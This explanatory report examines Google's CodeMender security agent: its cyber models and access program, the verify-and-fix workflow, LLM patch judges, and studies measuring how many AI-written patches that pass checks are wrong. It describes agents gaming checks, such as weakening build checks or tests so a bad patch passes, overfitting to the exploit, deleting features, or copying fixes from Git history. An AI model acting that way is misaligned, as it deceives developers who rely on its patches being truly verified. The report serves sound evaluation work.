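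Google also has cyber models, which it has either tuned for security work or allowed to do more of it. The mid-November overview lists three for CodeMender: Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and the cyber versions of two larger models, Argon and Carbon. Google Cloud states there that `cm verify` "works best with a cyber model", but does not quantify the difference.

General models such as Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have safety filters that can block requests to write an exploit or verify a vulnerability. The filters exist because an exploit that helps a developer confirm a flaw can also help a criminal use it. If a filter blocks a request, CodeMender tries again with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, or with the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash if the customer has no access to the Cyber model.

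A customer might therefore choose Argon for a difficult verification, only for the default model to do the crucial part. Google doesn't say in the overview whether CodeMender notifies the user when this happens. The overview predates support for Hydrogen and Neon and describes the fallback only for Argon and Carbon.

### Who can use the cyber models

Google limits the cyber models to members of its Fairwind Program, which it announced on 2 September 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as a limited access program for governments and trusted partners. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* adds software maintainers and critical infrastructure operators, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* mentions healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Google had similarly restricted its earlier cyber model. Google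 DeepMind (2026) explained in July that limited access would give defenders a head start while reducing the risk of misuse.

An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team. Google then runs a background check that covers the applicant's security history and its record of ethical operations. Members must also follow these rules:

- They may use the models for defensive and academic research purposes, including authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis.
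- Only their internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams may have access.
- Each user must log in individually with a form of multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, and the organisation must track how employees use the models.
- They may not share, redistribute or sell access.

Google promotes CodeMender as a tool for developers, but the rule about internal teams means that a developer outside the security team can't use a cyber model, even at a member company. The security team would have to verify the finding and then pass it to the developer, which adds one of the handovers that Google wants to remove.

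### Verifying flaws without a cyber model

Most companies will probably have to use the general models. These companies can still scan, verify and fix code, but their exploits are likely to fail more often than a Fairwind member's, so they are likely to dismiss more real flaws.

Price is not the main barrier. According to Google Cloud's price list, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber costs the same as ordinary 3.8 Flash will cost from January. A company outside Fairwind cannot get the same help by paying for a larger general model, because Argon and Carbon may block the request and fall back to 3.8 Flash. Paying for a larger model is more likely to help with scanning, which usually does not require a finished exploit.

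These companies also cannot switch to another supplier's model inside CodeMender, whose documentation lists only Gemini models. Since September, Google's platform has offered a preview of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some restrictions on Claude models for verified organisations doing defensive work. However, a company would have to use Claude separately and import the findings into CodeMender.

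If CodeMender cannot exploit a serious flaw, developers can either fix the code anyway or ask a human security tester. A small patch, such as adding a missing size check, may take less time than proving that an attacker could use the flaw. A large change to login code is more likely to break something, so it makes sense to ask a tester first.

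## Writing a fix and testing it

To repair a verified finding, a developer types `cm fix` followed by the finding's identifier. The September 2026 version of Google Cloud's guide to fixing vulnerabilities sets out what happens next:

1. **Write a patch.** The agent on Google's servers writes a candidate patch.
2. **Apply it to a copy.** CodeMender applies the patch to a copy of the source code inside the sandbox, which leaves the developer's own files alone.
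3. **Build and test.** It runs the project's build command, which compiles the program and runs the project's tests.
4. **Repeat the attack.** It reruns the exploit from the verification step to confirm that the attack no longer works.
5. **Ask the developer.** It asks for confirmation before it changes each file in the developer's workspace.

The exploit shows whether the patch stopped the attack, and the tests show whether the program still works. CodeMender needs both because an agent could stop almost any attack on a feature by removing the feature.

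The developer confirms changes one file at a time. If a patch changes three files and the developer accepts only two of the changes, the workspace will contain a combination that CodeMender never tested. Accepting or rejecting the whole patch is safer.

Developers can give the agent instructions with the `-c` flag. In the guide's example, the developer tells it to use a database function that keeps user input separate from database commands. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel suggest using the flag to describe a team's coding conventions. The flag is probably more valuable for giving the agent facts it cannot work out from the code, such as the longest record a program must accept.

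Another flag, `--no-cache`, makes CodeMender write a fresh patch, which implies that it may otherwise reuse an earlier one. The flag is useful if developers have changed the surrounding code since their last attempt.

### What the build and tests cover

The build command comes from the settings file. In the late November version of Google Cloud's setup page, the default is `make build && make test`, which compiles the project with Make, a common build tool, and runs the tests if the build succeeds. Projects that use other tools need their own command. If a team enters a command that only compiles the program, CodeMender will not run any tests.

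When the sandbox's network is closed, a test that needs a database on another machine will fail even if the patch is correct. A team could remove such tests from the build command, but should then run them separately before accepting the patch, because they often check whether different parts of a system still work together.

CodeMender now requires the build and tests to succeed before it marks a finding as fixed, so a test that was already failing can block every repair in the project. Running `cm build` before the first fix shows whether the unpatched code passes.

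CodeMender did not always enforce this requirement. Google Cloud's release notes list enforcement as a bug fix in version 0.10.0, released on 24 September, although the guide had presented building and testing as a standard step since August. Earlier versions could apparently mark a finding as fixed even if the patched program failed its tests. Teams that used one of these versions should rerun the build and tests for any findings it marked as fixed.

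The release notes record several other changes to `cm fix`:

- **5 October:** CodeMender began to stop the agent from changing build definitions, CI/CD pipelines, static analysis settings and repository settings that have nothing to do with the flaw. Without this rule, an agent whose patch failed a check could weaken the check.
- **28 October:** CodeMender began giving the agent the exact lines of the finding, so it no longer has to search the file for them.
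- **10 November:** Google fixed a bug that stopped CodeMender from applying some patches in large repositories, or in projects that mix Windows and Unix line endings. A correct patch could previously have failed for this reason.
- **11 November:** The build check began running inside the sandbox whenever the sandbox is on. This suggests that earlier versions ran the patched program's build and tests directly on the developer's machine, even though the guide described a sandboxed copy.

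The October rule does not mention test files. An agent sometimes has a good reason to change a test, for example if the test expects the program to accept dangerous input. But it could also make a bad patch pass by loosening the test that the patch fails. Developers should look closely at any patch that edits existing tests.

### Root causes and symptoms

A program often crashes some distance from the mistake that caused the crash. A patch that only prevents the crash leaves the mistake in place, and an attacker may find another way to exploit it. In October 2025, Popa and Flynn gave two examples of CodeMender tracing a flaw to its root cause.

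In one example, a crash report showed a buffer overflow in the heap, the memory that a program reserves while it runs. The agent studied the output of a debugger, searched the code, and traced the problem to how the program handled XML, a text format in which elements sit inside other elements. A program that reads XML usually keeps a stack, a list of the elements that have opened but not yet closed. This program managed its stack incorrectly. An obvious patch, a size check at the point of the crash, might have stopped the reported crash but left the stack error in place. The final patch changed only a few lines, but the agent had to work out which ones.

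The other example involved an object's lifetime, which is how long a program keeps a piece of data in memory. If a program releases the memory too early and then uses it again, an attacker may be able to put different data there in the meantime. The agent identified the cause, but its patch also had to change the project's custom system for generating C code. Running a generator again usually overwrites direct edits to its output, which is presumably why the agent changed the generator.

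DeepMind chose both examples, so they do not show how often CodeMender finds the root cause. They also come from the research system, which used Gemini Deep Think models. The product uses the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash by default, and the examples do not show how well that model would handle the same flaws.

Google has since applied CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for finding bugs in open-source software. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz sends CodeMender the details of a crash and the relevant source code. The agent explores several possible causes in parallel before it writes a patch. Google then checks that the patch compiles, resolves the crash and passes the functionality tests. During the beta, Google's engineers also review the patches.

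On its product page, Google Cloud promises that CodeMender's patches address the root cause, but none of the checks in the `cm fix` guide tests this directly. A patch that treats only the symptom can still compile, pass the project's tests and stop the exploit.

### The LLM judge

Google's LLM judge is a language model that checks patches. The Google Cloud product page describes the judge's aim as "program equivalence", meaning that the patch should remove the flaw without changing the program's intended behavior. The `cm fix` guide does not mention the judge.

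The word "intended" matters because a security patch has to change some behavior. Strictly equivalent programs do the same thing with every input, but the patched program must respond differently to the attack. The judge therefore has to decide which differences the developer would want.

Popa and Flynn showed this in the research system, where the agent changed a function and then used the judge to check whether the function still did the same job. When the judge found a problem, the agent used the feedback to correct its code. The system also had a critique tool, based on a language model, that highlighted differences between the original and modified code to help catch regressions.

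The guide does not mention the judge, so customers cannot tell from it when the judge runs, which model it uses, or whether an objection blocks the patch. The judge may run on Google's servers while the agent is still working on the patch.

A model that judges patches can consider behavior that no test covers, which makes it useful for projects with few tests. But its judgment is weaker evidence than the result of running the program. If the same model also wrote the patch, it may misunderstand the code the same way both times.

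### DeepMind's other tools

The research system had several tools for analysing programs, most of which programmers were using long before language models existed. The table shows which of these tools Google describes in the product's documentation and announcements.

| Tool | What it does | Described for the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Debugger | Pauses a running program so that the user can inspect its memory and follow it step by step | No |
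| Static analysis | Examines code without running it | Partly, for scanning |
| Dynamic analysis | Observes a program while it runs | Not by name |
| Differential testing | Gives two versions of a program the same input and compares the results | No |
| Fuzzing | Gives a program huge numbers of varied inputs to find any that make it crash | No |
| SMT solver | Works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions | No |
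| LLM judge | Assesses whether a patch preserves the program's behavior | Yes, but not in the `cm fix` guide |

The entry for static analysis is "partly" because Google Cloud says on the product page that CodeMender uses "advanced program analysis" to trace data through a program during scans, but does not name the tools or say whether CodeMender also uses them to test patches.

The product may still include some of the other tools. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel wrote in July that Google continuously updates the harness with DeepMind's latest research, including unnamed "security tools". The agent can also ask the client to run commands, so it could in principle use a debugger installed on the customer's machine. But a customer should not assume that CodeMender has fuzzed a patch or checked it with a solver.

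### An example with three patches

The following example is invented. A program saves customer records and is supposed to accept records of up to 4,096 bytes. This C function copies each record into a buffer, a reserved piece of memory, before storing it:

```c
void save_record(const char *record, size_t length) {
    char buffer[64];
    memcpy(buffer, record, length);
    store(buffer, length);
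}
```

The buffer holds 64 bytes, but the function never checks the length of the record. CodeMender's exploit sends a record of 80 bytes, and the last 16 overwrite neighbouring memory. Suppose the agent could write any of these patches:

- **Patch A** rejects records that are exactly 80 bytes long. The exploit stops working, but a record of 81 bytes still overflows the buffer.
- **Patch B** cuts every longer record down to 64 bytes without telling anyone. This removes the overflow but destroys customers' data.
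- **Patch C** rejects records over 4,096 bytes and otherwise reserves as much memory as the record needs. This is the correct patch.

Suppose also that the project's existing tests use only short records. This is quite likely, since a test with a long record might have exposed the flaw years ago.

| Check | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Existing tests, with short records only | Passes | Passes | Passes |
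| Exploit with 80 bytes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| New test that saves an ordinary 80-byte record and reads it back | **Fails** | **Fails** | Passes |
| Fuzzing with records of many lengths | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| SMT solver, asked whether the copy can overflow | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| LLM judge, asked whether normal behavior is unchanged | May pass | Should fail | Should pass |

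All three patches build, pass the existing tests and stop the exploit. The documented procedure checks only these three things. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes every check it was given, whether or not it is correct.

A single new test that checks whether the program saves an 80-byte record correctly would catch both bad patches, because Patch A rejects the record and Patch B cuts it short. The exploit only tests whether the record still corrupts memory.

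Fuzzing would quickly find that Patch A still overflows, especially with a tool that detects memory errors as they happen. It would probably miss the problem with Patch B, because cutting a record short does not crash the program. An SMT solver could catch Patch A's overflow without running the program, by showing that a length of 65 passes the new check even though the limit is 64. It would miss the problem with Patch B unless someone also used it to check whether the program keeps the whole record.

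Differential testing is of limited help here. For records of up to 64 bytes, the old program and all three patched versions behave the same way. For longer records, the old program overflows its buffer, so its output is not a reliable baseline.

The row for the LLM judge is only a prediction. Patch A changes the result for just one length, so a judge looking for changes in normal behavior might approve it. The judge would need to check separately whether the flaw was gone. Patch B should be easier to spot because the code visibly shortens the record.

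Even Patch C depends on the correct maximum size, which may not appear anywhere in the code. If the agent guessed 1,024 bytes, the program would reject legitimate records, and none of the existing tests would catch the mistake. A developer could prevent this by giving the agent the correct maximum with `-c`.

### Does CodeMender write new tests?

Google's documentation does not describe each patch coming with new tests for the repaired code, like the 80-byte test above, though deSouza's promise at launch that the platform "automatically generates tests to verify every fix" might suggest this.

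According to Google Cloud's September guide, CodeMender checks a patch with the build command and the exploit. The build command runs the customer's "existing test suite", according to Google Cloud's late November setup page. The Google Cloud release notes up to 23 November list many changes to `cm fix`, but none adds a step that writes regression tests. In its 2026 e-book, *AI Threat Defense*, Google Cloud promises only that CodeMender or Gemini tests each fix in a sandbox to prevent regressions.

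The claim is true in a narrower sense, because CodeMender generates the exploit and then uses it to test the patch. Google Cloud's August guide to reports mentions "verify tests" for fixed findings, which most likely means rerunning the exploit. But an exploit cannot show that the repaired feature works correctly, and some fixes may have no exploit to rerun. The same guide describes open findings as ready for either verification or patching, so a developer may try to fix a flaw that CodeMender has never exploited.

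The exploit is also not part of the project's tests, and colleagues who download the repository will not receive it because Git ignores its folder. If one of them later undoes the patch by mistake while merging code, the project's tests may still pass. A later CodeMender scan could find the flaw again and mark it as reopened, which Google Cloud says can happen after a bad merge, for example. A regression test could catch the mistake the next time the tests ran.

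Codex Security seems to go further. In its instructions for the tool, OpenAI advises developers to read every changed source and regression-test file before accepting a patch, which implies that the tool's patches can include tests. If one model writes both the patch and the tests, they could have the same blind spots, but a developer can at least read the tests and keep them in the project.

CodeMender might also write a regression test if a developer asks for one with `-c`. Google does not document how the agent handles such requests, so the developer would need to check whether the patch includes the test and the build command runs it.

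### What a fix proves when a project has few tests

If a project has no tests, a successful `cm fix` shows that the patched program compiles and that one exploit no longer works on it. This is useful evidence, since the exploit worked before the patch. But it does not show that a slightly different attack would fail, or that the program still works correctly. In the example above, a patch that made `save_record` return immediately without saving anything would pass both checks.

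If there is no exploit either, the documented checks show only that the program compiles. The patch may still be good, and the LLM judge may have examined it, but the developer has to read the code to confirm that the patch removes the flaw.

A team can get much stronger evidence by writing a few tests before it runs `cm fix`. The most useful inputs are usually those close to a limit. In the record example, the team could test inputs of 64, 65, 80, 4,096 and 4,097 bytes. The program should save the first four in full and reject the last. If these tests are part of the project's normal test suite, the build command will run them on every patch CodeMender proposes.

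For C and C++ programs, the team could also build the tests with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it detects certain memory errors. Without it, a small overflow may damage memory but cause no visible failure. Since the build command can be any shell command, it could include a short fuzzing run. Fuzzing would slow each fix, so it makes most sense for code that handles untrusted data.

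The team should run new tests on both the old code and the patched code. The tests for longer records should fail before the patch and pass afterwards. If they pass both times, they may not trigger the flaw. The test for a 64-byte record should pass both times, because it checks behavior that already worked.

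## Whether passing the checks shows that a fix is correct

Most programs can receive more inputs than anyone could test. The exploit and the project's tests cover only a few of them, so a patch that passes can still be wrong on the rest. Other repair tools have the same weakness. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass a rerun of the exploit, the developers' tests and a round of fuzzing while attackers can still reach the flaw by another path.

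### Estimating how many accepted patches are wrong

Suppose an agent writes a large number of candidate patches, and a share *p* of them are correct. Of the correct patches, a share *s* pass the checks. Of the wrong ones, a share *m* also pass. The correct patches that pass then make up *ps* of all the candidates, and the wrong ones that pass make up (1 − *p*)*m*. This gives the share of accepted patches that are wrong:

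```
(1 − p)m / (ps + (1 − p)m)
```

For example, if there are 100 candidate patches with *p* = 0.7, *s* = 1 and *m* = 1/3, all 70 correct patches pass, and so do 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The checks accept 80 patches, and 10 of those (12.5%) are wrong.

The share of accepted patches that are wrong depends on how hard the flaws are as well as on the checks. If only 40 of the 100 candidates were correct, the same checks would let through 20 of the 60 wrong ones, and a third of the accepted patches would be wrong. A team that gets good results fixing missing size checks should not expect the same results on complicated flaws in its login code.

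Stricter checks reduce *m*, but they may also reduce *s*. Suppose the team in the first example adds a test that halves *m* to 1/6 but also rejects a fifth of the correct patches. Now 56 correct patches and 5 wrong ones pass. The share of accepted patches that are wrong falls to about 8%, but the team loses 14 correct patches.

An agent that can read the exploit may also write a patch that fits the exploit too closely, which raises *m*. *P2Patch* (2026) notes that repair systems often use the same exploit twice, first to guide the patch and then to judge it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measured the effect on 62 flaws in Go programs. When the agent could read the exploit's source code, the share of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. The share that also passed the project developers' own tests rose much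 less, from 41.9% to 48.4%.

If those developers' tests correctly separate good patches from bad ones, *m* for the exploit check rose from about 47% to about 91% once the agent had seen the exploit, meaning that nearly all of its wrong patches stopped it. CodeMender's agent writes the exploit during verification, so it has probably seen the attack that its patch needs to stop.

### Studies that checked AI-written patches again

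Since 2025, several groups of researchers have taken AI-written patches that passed the usual checks and applied a stricter one.

In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave Passerine, a simple repair agent they built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20 attempts at each of 178 bugs from Google's internal tracker. They counted a bug as plausibly fixed if at least one attempt passed its tests, then compared the passing patches with the engineers' fixes by hand. The comparison lowered the success rate from 78% to 62% for 50 bugs reported by sanitizers, which are tools that detect memory and threading errors. For 50 bugs in which tests failed when run in a different order, the rate fell from 68% to 24%. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, and many of the bugs had nothing to do with security.

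In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 209 security flaws from 20 open-source projects, including the PHP and Python interpreters. They ran three repair tools on each flaw, with two models per tool and five attempts per combination. As a stricter check, they used the new tests that developers had added when fixing each flaw. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the exploit and passed the existing tests, 1,250 failed the new ones.

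One of their examples involves PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two limits. The function crashed on certain combinations of argument types. A repair tool stopped the crash by adding a check, just where the crash occurred, that rejected any argument that was not text. But PHP's specification allows a call such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which mixes a number with text and should return a list of numbers. With the patch, this call returned an error. The patch still passed PHP's existing tests because they did not cover this case.

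Yu and colleagues also reviewed the 1,702 patches that passed the new tests. They judged 172 of these incorrect too, because the patches used improvised workarounds to get past security or functional checks. With the earlier failures, this brings the share of wrong patches to 48%.

Le and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the PHP study, used a similar method on 112 flaws in C/C++, Go and Rust. They ran three generations of Claude models in the same agent. From Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Claude Opus 4.7, the share of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 77.7% to 90.2%, and the share that passed the developers' new tests rose from 43.8% to 60.7%. But a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the exploit still failed the new tests. The projects' existing tests were little help in finding these patches, since about 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed those tests.

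*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), probably the most demanding of these studies, tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. It was designed to prevent two shortcuts. An agent can add a check where the program crashed, so the study used flaws whose real fix lies elsewhere in the code. An agent can also remember a fix that its model saw in training, so the study moved old flaws into newer versions of each program and rewrote the surrounding code.

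The second shortcut seems to be common. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches on *SEC-bench*, an earlier set of security tasks, closely matched the developers' published fixes. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passed 97.3% of the SEC-bench patching tasks with the GPT-5.6 Sol model, but these tasks require a patch to stop only one exploit.

For their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues tested each patch with additional inputs that crashed the original program. They also ran the project's unit tests and checked that the patched program produced the same output as a correctly repaired version when given harmless inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex stopped the original exploit in 97.2% of tasks but passed every test in only 59.2%. About half of the failed patches (41 of 81) added an incomplete check close to the crash. Another agent stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library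 that analyses network traffic, by deleting a block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

| Study | Models | Passed the first check | Passed the stricter check | Share of passes that then failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rondon and colleagues, machine-reported bugs | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 41% |
| Rondon and colleagues, human-reported bugs | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.6% | 17.9% | 30% |
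| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.1% | 27.1% | 42% |
| Shen and colleagues, average of 11 agents | Several, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 83.1% | 45.3% | 45% |
| Shen and colleagues, best agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Le and colleagues, newest model | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 33% |

The rows are not directly comparable because their first checks differed. Yu and colleagues' first check included both the exploit and the existing tests, which makes it the closest to CodeMender's. In the last three rows, the first check was the exploit alone. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), which examined 33 studies, concludes that labels such as "correct" and "resolved" often hide differences of this kind. A vendor's use of "verified" can hide them too.

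The stricter checks can also give wrong results. In one of Le and colleagues' test runs, an agent correctly repaired a flaw in Fiber, a web framework, and also improved the project's tests. The scoring program could not add the developers' new tests because the agent had edited the same file, so it recorded a failure. Le and colleagues later changed their procedure to prevent this. *PatchEval* (2025), a set of 230 vulnerabilities, revised its tests in July 2026 because some had accepted only one particular fix. On the revised version, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 193 of the 230, or 84%.

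The checks can also accept incomplete fixes. Shen and colleagues reviewed Codex patches that had passed their full set of checks and found that 7.1% still left part of the underlying flaw in place. Their benchmark is deliberately difficult, so an agent should do better on a typical company's list of flaws. The studies are good evidence that a substantial share of plausible patches are wrong, but they can't establish the rate for a particular codebase.

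### The AI Cyber Challenge and what followed

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in C and Java. The organisers had added 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written by hand for the competition. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

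Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*. The winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, had a patch accuracy of 83.8%, and the runner-up, Trail of Bits' Buttercup, had 79.2%. Shellphish reached 100%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to the flaws it happened to patch. The two least accurate systems they list scored 31.7% and 23.3%, mainly because they submitted many invalid patches for a few of the programs.

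By the winning team's own count, Atlantis produced plausible patches for 42 flaws, and the organisers awarded points for 31 of them (about 74%) after inspecting the patches by hand (*ATLANTIS*, 2025). This share is probably lower than the official accuracy because it counts flaws, while the official accuracy counts submissions, and one patch can cover several flaws.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same 63 flaws. Experts reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 from a small agent that had been part of Atlantis. One rejected patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave some pixels at the edges of the picture the wrong colour.

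Team Atlanta repeated the exercise in early 2026 with newer models. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of agent and model, each given up to three attempts at each of the same 63 flaws. The team reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the flaws, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. Even so, about 20% of the plausible patches from the best combination were wrong, as were about 40% of those from the worst.

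The reviewers found 145 wrong patches and sorted them by type, with some patches in more than one group. The largest group contained 55 patches that changed or broke something the program was supposed to do. Thirty-eight treated the symptom instead of the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak or incomplete. A single new exploit might expose a weak check, but it would probably miss most of the patches in the largest group.

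The specialised systems from the competition have since fallen behind general coding agents. In 2026, Shen and colleagues ran Atlantis, Buttercup and a third finalist, RoboDuck, with up-to-date models. Atlantis solved 48.4% of the tasks, compared with 59.2% for Codex, despite having up to four times the budget per task. Shen and colleagues partly attribute this to fixed procedures that the Atlantis team had designed for weaker models. For example, one part of Atlantis could change only one function per patch.

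### What the results mean for CodeMender

None of these studies tested CodeMender, but Shen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was CodeMender's default model until late August 2026. They ran it in OpenHands, an open-source agent, where its fixes stopped the original exploit in 77.9% of tasks and passed all the checks in 44.1%. CodeMender has a different harness and now uses a newer model by default, so its results could be much better.

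Research on harnesses does not settle how much better a specialised one performs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Buttercup solved 42.7% of the PatchBench tasks and RoboDuck 29.6%, so a harness built for security work can perform worse than a general one with the same model. But a specialised harness can also help. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), a maintainer of the LLVM compiler project reviewed patches from a general agent and from one built for compiler bugs. The specialised agent produced 22% more patches that passed the tests and 38% more that the maintainer judged valid.

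A company could test CodeMender on flaws that its developers have already fixed in its own code. It would restore the vulnerable versions and withhold the real fixes and any tests that came with them. After running `cm fix`, it would run the withheld tests and ask a developer to review the patches that passed.

The company should also remove the project's Git history from the test copy. Le and colleagues saw an agent search the history for an earlier fix to the same problem and reproduce it almost line by line. Private code is better than public code for such a trial because the fix is less likely to be in the model's training data.

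A small trial can't rule out a fairly high error rate among accepted patches. If all 30 accepted patches in a trial are correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### How much an LLM judge can help

In the first example above, the checks accepted 70 correct patches and 10 wrong ones. If an LLM judge then rejects 6 of the wrong patches and mistakenly rejects 7 correct ones, 63 correct patches and 4 wrong ones remain. The share of wrong patches falls from 12.5% to 6%.

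If the judge is prone to the same errors as the first model, it might reject only 2 of the 10 wrong patches. The share of wrong patches would then be 11%, hardly better than with no judge, and the team would still lose the 7 good patches.

There is some indirect evidence that models share mistakes, even models from different companies. Yu and colleagues studied patches from an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. For 28% of the flaws, all the plausible patches failed the developers' new tests. Shen and colleagues found 67 tasks that none of their 11 agents could solve.

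Team Atlanta describes a case based on Wireshark, a program that records and analyses network traffic. Many agents wrote patches that relied on the length stated in a network packet, which an attacker can set to any value. A judge that also relied on this length would probably approve such a patch. Using a judge from a different company may therefore help less than expected.

The competition results don't show how much the judges contributed. Three of the seven finalists used a judge, and their patch accuracy ranged from 23.3% to 100%. The least accurate of the three used its judge only on patches for flaws it had failed to exploit.

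Team Atlanta had better results when it collected plausible patches from different agents and asked GPT-5.3 Codex to choose the one most likely to be correct. The chosen patches were generally at least as good as those of the best single agent, and three candidates worked about as well as a larger number. Comparing patches seems to make an overcomplicated or superficial fix easier to spot. But using three candidates roughly triples the cost of producing a fix, and the model can't choose a correct patch if all three are wrong.

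### Stronger checks and what they cost

Testing a patch with variations of the original exploit can reveal that the fix is incomplete. Shen and colleagues used a fuzzer that generates these variations, and in ten minutes it typically found 33 new inputs that triggered the same flaw. A second fuzzer, which explored the program more widely, typically found four. Between 16% and 23% of the patches from the three best agents stopped the original exploit but failed against at least one of the new inputs. *P2Patch* searches for an exploit that works against the patched program and then uses it to improve the patch.

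For a C or C++ program that already has a fuzzing setup, the extra check might take 20 minutes per flaw. If a project doesn't have one, somebody needs to write a small program that feeds inputs to the vulnerable code. Searching for exploits with a language model also uses tokens, and CodeMender's general models may refuse to write exploits.

Fuzzing the patched program can reveal a crash that the patch left in place or introduced. Shellphish fuzzed each patch for five minutes during the competition and had the highest accuracy, but the team with the lowest accuracy also fuzzed its patches, so fuzzing alone does not explain Shellphish's accuracy. Fuzzing would also have missed the PHP patch's rejection of valid arguments, because the program returned an ordinary error rather than crashing.

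**Differential testing**, which compares the program's results before and after the patch, can reveal this kind of mistake. AutoPatchBench, Meta's benchmark for AI-written security fixes, uses a version of this check that compares the internal state of individual functions (Meta, 2025). Shen and colleagues warn that two correct programs can reach the same result in different ways, so they compared only the final output. Without that comparison, the average agent's score would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. They also reviewed the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this check and found that all 18 were wrong.

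Shen and colleagues could compare each patched program with a correctly repaired one, which a company fixing a new flaw does not yet have. The company can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, but a correct patch may be meant to change some results. A developer then has to decide which differences are acceptable, which could take a while if the patch changes thousands of results.

**Machine-checked proof.** A proof can cover every input within its stated limits, including those that no tester would think to try. A person or a model first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The model then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a separate program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the model's mistakes in the proof do no harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof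 and the model must try again.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. In its October 2026 report, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. The report describes how Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with Theorem, a software verification company.

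RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library, would not crash under stated conditions. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof for it, which is close to what a CodeMender customer would want. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that an ordinary fuzzing run would be unlikely to try.

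The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. They do not directly cover the same library compiled for the Intel or Arm processors in most servers and phones.

A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. Proving that the earlier `save_record` function never overflows its buffer would not rule out the patch that cut customers' records short.

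Some specifications do cover a program's intended behavior. A post on kirancodes describes a theorem about a compression library written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. This would rule out a patch that silently lost part of a file. But it covers only files produced by the library's own compressor, and an attacker would more likely send a file that no compressor would create. A team repairing a flaw in the decompression code would need another theorem for those files.

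## Rewriting older code to remove whole classes of flaw

The `cm fix` command repairs one known flaw at a time. In October 2025, Popa and Flynn also described a "proactive" use of CodeMender, in which the agent changes code so that a whole class of flaw cannot occur, or so that attackers cannot exploit it. Suppose a program has 50 unchecked buffers and an attacker could overflow three of them. A proactive rewrite would protect all 50, so nobody would need to identify the vulnerable three.

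Rewriting older code is harder to test than a repair, because there is no single exploit to rerun and most of the code the agent changes was already working. Testing therefore has to rely mainly on checks that the program still behaves as it did before.

### How a bounds annotation works

This C function should set every entry in a table to zero:

```c
void clear_table(int *table, unsigned count) {
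    for (unsigned i = 0; i <= count; ++i)
        table[i] = 0;
}
```

C numbers the entries of a 10-entry table from 0 to 9. Because the programmer wrote `<=` instead of `<`, the loop continues to 10 and overwrites whatever comes after the table in memory. C does not catch the mistake because `table` is a pointer, which holds the table's starting address but not its length.

The Clang compiler has an extension called `-fbounds-safety` that supplies the missing check. The programmer adds an annotation to the pointer:

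```c
void clear_table(int *__counted_by(count) table, unsigned count)
```

This tells the compiler that the table has `count` entries. Before each write, the compiler inserts a check equivalent to `if (i >= count) trap();`, where `trap()` stops the program immediately. The program would clear the 10 entries and then stop, without touching the memory beyond them. According to Clang's *Implementation plans for -fbounds-safety*, the compiler adds a check wherever it cannot verify an access in advance, then relies on later optimisation to remove redundant checks.

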